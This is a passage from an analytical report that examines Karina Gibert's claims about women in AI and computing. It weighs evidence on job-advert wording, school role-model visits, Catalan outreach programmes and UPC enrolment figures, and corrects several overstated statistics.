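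*Words Matter* (2024) also describes a test of Gibert's remedy at Uber, which had a poor result for employers who want more women on their AI teams. Researchers randomly showed 60,000 people one of two versions of adverts for more than 600 corporate jobs. One version left out optional and superfluous qualifications. Applications rose by 7%, but by similar amounts for men and women, so the pool of applicants did not become more balanced. The shorter lists attracted less skilled women and lost some highly skilled ones, while the additional men came from across the range of skill.

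Clearer requirements in job adverts look more promising than shorter ones. The experiments in *Whether to Apply* found that in fields associated with men, qualified women were significantly less likely to apply than equally qualified men. Women's Agenda's *Vague language in job ads push women away, new research shows* reports that in one experiment, freelancers could choose between an intermediate job and a better-paid expert one. Only 6% of women applied for the expert job, compared with 22% of qualified men. When the advert stated the exact test scores required, 29% of women applied.

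Gibert is right that the wording of a job advert can deter capable women from applying, but her figure exaggerates how differently men and women treat a list of requirements. Her advice to list only the core requirements is still sensible if the advert makes clear that these are the minimum. The Behavioural Insights Team, where Nicks and colleagues worked, similarly recommends that recruiters try prompting managers to list only requirements that a candidate would be rejected for lacking.

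### Educating the people who buy and use AI

Gibert told Ara that everyone involved with AI needs greater awareness, including those who invent, buy, sell, use and consume it, and complained that nobody teaches its impact in schools. Her concern goes beyond gender. In 2021 she gave Bruguera the example of a free app that offers advice on healthy living while its maker builds a profile of each user. An employer or insurer might later use that profile to turn someone down, so people should know what they authorise when they click.

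In an interview with Rybalchenko, *We need to turn the education system upside down to its core*, Gibert said that parents also need some of this knowledge so that they can tell when their children misuse AI. She thinks bans don't work and would rather have children try a problem themselves, check a chatbot's answers against other sources and learn to detect its mistakes.

The free online course ciutadanIA was created for the general public under the Catalan government's AI strategy. Its name combines the Catalan word for citizenship with the Catalan abbreviation for AI. In May 2025, Gibert told Barcelona City Council that the course was being updated and that its material also served as a basis for training in companies.

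Chen, Jang and Sundar's experiments suggest that such a course should teach people to ask how often a product fails for women and how often for men, rather than to look for bias in training data. Their participants rarely saw a problem in the training pictures, but they started to notice one when the system made more mistakes on Black faces than on white ones. The public also seldom sees training data. Another option is to teach people while they use AI. In a separate experiment that Penn State described, Chen and colleagues coached users as they wrote requests for AI images. The coaching made users more aware of bias, but they found the system more frustrating than one without it.

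Public awareness also matters to Gibert because she thinks good systems need people to use them. Asked whether a feminist AI is possible, she told Ara that it clearly is, but that if someone creates one, "society must consume it". She did not define "feminist AI" there, but going by her other remarks, she probably means AI that mixed teams build with a gender perspective and data that represent women.

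Her condition is an obstacle, since a man whose video-call software works well for him has little reason to pay for software that also works for women. Customers can at least choose their video-call software, but a woman who applies for a loan cannot choose the bank's algorithm and may never find out how it treats other women. As the customer, the bank could refuse to buy a credit program until the supplier shows separate error rates for women and men.

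## Why few girls choose computing, and programmes to change that

Employers can build mixed teams only if enough women train for the work, and few do. In September 2021 Gibert told Bruguera that women made up about 25% of students on technology degrees but only 12% in computer engineering. She thinks girls lose interest long before they apply to university, so much of her campaigning takes place in schools.

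### The free-choice argument

According to Gibert, girls get the message from an early age, through family, school, advertising and even presents, that caring for people is their role. They come to prefer social and caring activities, and they have few examples to the contrary because they rarely see a famous woman technologist on television and seldom know one personally. Gibert concludes that a girl who turns away from technology has not chosen freely, because her surroundings have already led her to identify with a stereotype.

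Gibert and Valls cite research on young children, including an experiment by Bian, Leslie and Cimpian (2017). At five, girls and boys were equally likely to associate being "really, really smart" with their own sex. By six or seven, girls were less likely to do so, and less keen than boys on a game for very clever children. These findings matter for computing only if children think computing requires brilliance, because the experiment did not cover technology.

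By Gibert's standard, hardly anyone chooses freely, because upbringing shapes everyone's preferences, including those of the boys who choose computing. A woman who tried programming, disliked it and became a nurse could fairly object that the choice was her own. Gibert's argument is more useful as a prediction that more girls would choose computing if they grew up with different messages than as a claim about freedom.

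A common reply is that men and women would still differ in their interests. Su, Rounds and Armstrong (2009) combined interest questionnaires from about half a million people and found that men tended to prefer working with things and women working with people. The difference was 0.93 standard deviations, which means the average man has a stronger preference for things than roughly 82% of women. Even women who study computing tend to prefer its people-oriented specialisms, according to Diario Digital's *Las estudiantes de Informática tienen mejores notas que sus compañeros* (2023). If some of this difference is innate, better messages would narrow the gap but not close it.

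But questionnaires can't show where an interest came from. Master, Meltzoff and Cheryan (2021) told eight- and nine-year-olds that girls were less interested than boys in a particular computing activity. The girls then showed less interest in it than in a similar activity that wasn't described that way, so a single remark can put girls off, at least for a while.

Gibert's experience as a student is also evidence against a purely innate explanation. She told Pou that about 30% of her fellow computing students were women, compared with 7% around 2018. Inborn preferences don't change in thirty years. The fall may look worse than it was, though, because the share of women can fall even if their number doesn't. If a course grows from 30 women and 70 men to 30 women and 400 men, the share of women falls from 30% to 7%. That would still leave the question of why the growth attracted only men.

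Young women avoid some technical subjects but not others. In *Programa “Aquí STEAM”*, Garrido Soriano (2019) reports that women made up 14% of new students in computer engineering at UPC and 24% in aerospace, but 44% in biosystems engineering and 46% in architecture and building. Interests probably explain a good part of the gap, but what girls hear about a subject affects those interests, and a campaign can change what they hear.

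### Six lines of action and a regional network

Gibert and Valls divide the work of a women's group into six lines of action:

- inspiring schoolchildren to consider AI
- teaching it to university students
- short courses for people with a technical background who want to work in AI, which they call re-skilling
- introductory courses for professionals from other fields, or up-skilling
- making women in AI visible
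- putting those women in touch with one another

The last two lines supply speakers and teachers for the others. donesIAcat, the group the paper bases this scheme on, covers all the Catalan-speaking territories, from Valencia to the south of France and Alghero in Sardinia. It has six local branches and one for women working abroad. Each local branch has a representative who knows the area, so a school in Lleida can get a speaker from nearby. Members exchange news on WhatsApp, and most meet once a year at the Catalan AI association's conference. Gibert and Valls think this works in a small region where members can know one another, but that a larger region would need a hierarchy.

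Members often visit schools through programmes that others run. UPC launched Aquí STEAM in 2018–19 to reach girls between 9 and 14, before they decide what to study. In a typical visit of 60 to 90 minutes, a woman describes her work and the class tries a logic puzzle or asks questions. Attendance is compulsory, so she also meets girls who would never sign up for a technology event. donesIAcat's stand at the youth festival of Barcelona's Mobile World Congress could reach about 25,000 pupils, but most who stop there already like science.

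Another campaign reached adults as well as children. In early 2023 Catalonia's regional railway, FGC, displayed maps that replaced station names with the names of women computer engineers. A code beside each name led to a short profile. Gibert told Pou that many people imagine a computer engineer as an unsociable person who programs all day in a bunker. The women on the map included the head of the Port of Barcelona's computer systems and specialists in health and cybersecurity. If parents pass on the stereotype, as Gibert believes, a map on their train to work may be a good way to reach them.

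Women in Data Science (WiDS) Barcelona is for people further along, such as computing students, who could get job leads at its events. It would offer little to a nine-year-old. The parent movement began at Stanford University, and its events are for a general audience but have only women as speakers. Gibert has been the Barcelona ambassador since 2021. WiDS-Barcelona (2022) lists Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI in Sweden, among the first year's speakers. The May 2025 programme included a panel on data in industry, with women from HP, Schneider Electric and a tourism company. Gibert told Rybalchenko that the aim was to build a network and give younger women role models.

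Top Secret Rosies, the AI course for women, is the most intensive of the programmes. It is named after the women who programmed ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Women from UPC's AI research centre designed the course, which emphasises health and wellbeing and is open to final-year students and recent graduates. Afterwards the students compete in a challenge supported by companies, and the winners get a scholarship for a master's degree in AI. The first edition received 53 applications for 21 places, and some participants won internships at international companies.

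More than two women applied for every place on the course, so enrolment was limited by a lack of places rather than a lack of interest. But these women had already chosen demanding degrees, so the course could move a mathematician into AI without increasing the number of women in technical fields. If the organisers had drawn lots among the suitable applicants, they could have measured the course's effect by later comparing the careers of those who got in with those who did not.

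By 2025 the course had become Top Rosies Talent, according to Gibert's CV in the WiDS-Barcelona programme. The CV lists the course as starting in 2021, with no end date. It also lists Gibert as leader of TFemTIC, a project that started in 2025, but includes no results for either the course or the project.

### Everyday role models and Marie Curie

Gibert told Pou that a little girl does not want to be like Marie Curie, and that girls need everyday role models. Gibert and Valls more mildly consider pioneers such as Ada Lovelace a good starting point, but say that a woman who talks about her own motivation and current projects usually makes a stronger impression. Catalonia has women who could do this. Women made up more than a fifth of its ICT specialists in 2025 and 17% of the heads of companies' ICT departments, according to Cercle Tecnològic's *Baròmetre de la DonaTIC a Catalunya 2026* (2026).

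The best test of such visits comes from France. Breda, Grenet and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls Towards STEM?*, sent 56 women with scientific careers into 98 secondary schools in the Paris region for one-hour sessions. They randomly chose which classes got a visit and followed nearly 20,000 pupils. Among girls in the final year of the science track, the visits raised enrolment in selective science and technology programmes by about three percentage points, from roughly 11%. That is a large effect for a one-hour session, equal to about one extra girl in every 30.

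The effect came mainly from girls who were already good at maths, and the visits made no significant difference to the subject choices of pupils two years younger. The second finding is awkward for Gibert, who told Bruguera that her groups go to girls "as small as we can". An early visit might still change attitudes that matter later, but the French results support sending more speakers to 17-year-olds. The most effective speakers also improved pupils' view of scientific careers without dwelling on how few women have them, whereas Gibert's campaigns often start from that shortage.

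The Spanish evidence is weaker. In *Girls in STEM: Is It a Female Role-Model Thing?* (2020), González-Pérez, Mateos de Cabo and Sáinz surveyed 304 girls aged 12 to 16 before and after women from technical professions spoke at their schools. Afterwards the girls enjoyed maths more, expected to do better at it and were more inclined towards technical careers. But the study had no comparison group, and the girls may have given answers they thought the speakers would like. It also measured intentions, whereas Breda and colleagues had enrolment records.

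Neither team compared ordinary professionals with famous scientists. Their results support sending a local engineer into a classroom, but they can't show that a lesson on Marie Curie would be less effective. Gibert's preference still seems sensible, if only because pupils can ask a visitor how she got her job.

### Women computing students at UPC

Gibert treats the rising share of women at her faculty, the Facultat d'Informàtica de Barcelona, as evidence that the campaigns work. She has given several versions of the figures, usually without saying whether she meant new students or all students. The faculty's own count is in its annual report, *Memòria Acadèmica Curs 2024-2025* (2026).

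| Period | Women | Group counted | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibert's student days | 30% | unclear | Pou |
| About 2018 | 7% | unclear | Bruguera |
| 2019 | 14% | new computing students, UPC | Garrido Soriano |
| 2019 | 7% | computing students, UPC | Gibert and Valls |
| About 2020 | 5% | unclear | Alto |
| 2021 | 12% | unclear | Bruguera |
| 2021 | 14% | computing students, UPC | Gibert and Valls |
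| 2022–23 | 17.4% | all the faculty's degree students | Facultat d'Informàtica de Barcelona |
| Early 2023 | 20% | unclear | Pou |
| 2023–24 | 17.9% | all the faculty's degree students | Facultat d'Informàtica de Barcelona |
| 2024–25 | 20.6% | all the faculty's degree students | Facultat d'Informàtica de Barcelona |
| Early 2026 | over 22% | unclear | Alto |

Gibert's recent figures are broadly accurate. The 20% she gave in 2023 is slightly above the faculty's 17.4%, but could easily be right for new students. Her latest figure matches the 22.3% for 2024–25 when master's students are included.

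The 5% starting figure is much less certain. It comes from Alto's *Experts Warn AI Risks Bias Without Women in Training*, a summary of a report by the Andorran newspaper Altaveu. According to Alto, Gibert said that the share rose from 5% to over 22% in six years, but her earlier figures were 7% in 2019 and at least 12% in 2021. The summary mistakenly says that male-dominated teams build tools that favour women, so the 5% may be wrong too.

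The 14% for 2019 is a bigger problem, because it would mean that women's share of new students had already reached the level that Gibert and Valls report for 2021. Both 2019 figures could be correct if the 7% covered all students rather than just new ones, or covered only the Barcelona faculty. Suppose a four-year degree has 7% women overall but 14% in its first year. If every later intake also has 14%, the overall share rises to about 12% in two years as the older students leave, even though girls have become no more interested. This could explain the whole rise only if women averaged below 5% of the older years, which seems very low, but it might explain part of it.

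The faculty's takeover in 2024–25 of a bioinformatics degree that it runs with three other universities also partly explains the latest increase. That year the faculty gained 95 women and 58 men among its degree students, compared with 27 women and 65 men the year before. In June 2025 the Facultat d'Informàtica de Barcelona's *Pla i Política de Promoció per a la FIB* (2025) still described a strong gender bias in computer engineering, the faculty's largest degree.

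Garrido Soriano wrote in 2019 that UPC expected women to make up 30% of students on its male-dominated technical degrees within five years. In 2024–25, women's share of computing students was still more than nine percentage points below that. The forecast covered several kinds of engineering, so the computing figure alone is not enough to judge whether it came true.

### What the rise says about the programmes

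Gibert told Bruguera in 2021 that the increase from 7% to 12% showed that the campaigns were starting to work. But the oldest children in the first year of Aquí STEAM were 14 and could not have started university before about autumn 2022, so only work with older teenagers could have had an effect by 2021. Gibert and Valls still present the rise as a sign of the campaigns' effect, though they acknowledge that they have not done a formal study and need more time to collect rigorous evidence.

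In those years the faculty also opened an AI degree, in 2021, and AI became far more prominent. Stiffer competition for places could also have helped girls if the girls who applied had better school marks than the boys. Across Spain, women's share of computing students rose from about 12% to 14% between 2016 and 2021, so at least some of UPC's increase might have happened anyway. UPC did much better than the country as a whole if it started from 7%, but only modestly better if it started from 14%.

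The Catalan government could test whether school visits change which degrees girls apply for. Its education department records pupils' degree applications, and Gibert and Valls have already used those records. If the organisers chose at random which schools to visit first, the department could later compare applications from girls at those schools and at schools not yet visited.

An evaluation would need money, and the groups have little. Gibert estimated in 2021 that 80% of the activity relied on volunteers. She and Valls write that donesIAcat's members mostly prepare their activities unpaid, outside working hours, and can't plan anything that takes too much effort or material. This work falls on the women the programmes are supposed to help. Only 13 of the 70 researchers at UPC's AI centre were women when the paper appeared, and those women also ran Top Secret Rosies. Unless universities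 count such work towards promotion, it may slow the careers of the women who do it. Gibert and Valls want to involve more men, who could take over some of the organising.

### Presenting computing as useful to people

Gibert and Valls argue that girls who want to help people overlook computing because they do not realise it can do that. In 2021, women made 16% of the applications to pure ICT degrees in Catalonia, but 30% of those to double programmes that combined ICT with subjects such as biotechnology or business. The AI degree, which its founders promoted by stressing its value to society, attracted 45% women.

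Women may make up a larger share of applicants for the double degree (30%, compared with 16% for pure degrees) because biotechnology already attracts many women. The double degree may bring in future biotechnologists who want some computing, without persuading anyone who had ruled out technology. Its effect on the overall share of women also depends on how many people apply. If 1,000 people apply for pure degrees and 100 for double ones, women make 190 of the 1,100 applications, or 17.3%, only slightly more than the 16% for pure degrees alone.

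The 45% is more impressive, because AI is central to computing. But it comes from the start of a new and fashionable degree, and nobody promoted the same degree in the old way to a comparable group of pupils. If the degree took 50 students a year (a figure assumed for illustration) and 45% of them were women, it would have supplied about 45 of the faculty's 380 women by 2022–23. Women would then have made up 16% of students on the faculty's other degrees. When Gibert and Valls wrote, the faculty was redesigning its promotion of computer engineering along the same lines. That is a better test of the message, since the degree already existed, but the faculty later complained about gender bias, which suggests that any effect has been limited.

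This approach also fits poorly with the free-choice argument. If society pushes girls towards caring roles, advertising computing as a way to care for people uses that pressure instead of resisting it. Gibert could answer that she is correcting a factual mistake. When she asks pupils what computer engineers do, they describe a dishevelled programmer who eats over the keyboard, and a girl who pictures this knows too little about the work to make a good choice. Accurate information would also help boys who want to work in health.

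### The job-market case

Gibert also appeals to girls' economic interests. She told Bruguera that, according to all the international studies, more than 85% of jobs would be in technology by 2025. She warned that women without technical training therefore risked being excluded from the labour market within a few years. "It has taken us twenty centuries to get out of the kitchen," she said, adding that women should not now shut themselves out of technology.

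If the forecast referred to technology jobs, it was far off, since ICT specialists held only about 5% of jobs in the EU in 2024. Gibert may have been thinking of a 2017 claim by the Institute for the Future and Dell that 85% of the jobs of 2030 did not yet exist. Or she may have meant jobs that involve using digital technology, which would make the number more plausible. But using software at work, as an accountant does, does not require a degree in computer engineering.

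Gibert made a better-supported claim with Rybalchenko in January 2025, when she called these professions well paid and promising. In the 2024–25 annual report of UPC's computing faculty, its dean, Anna Rio Doval, still described graduates' employment as good. In US payroll records, however, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers fared better. They linked the fall to AI, although higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring may also have contributed.

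Those figures are for another country and more than a year old, so they do not show that a Catalan graduate in 2026 will struggle. But they do make any general promise of plentiful jobs risky, especially one made to young children. A nine-year-old who meets an engineer at school in 2026 would graduate in about 2039, and nobody can say with confidence what junior programmers will do by then or whether companies will still hire them.
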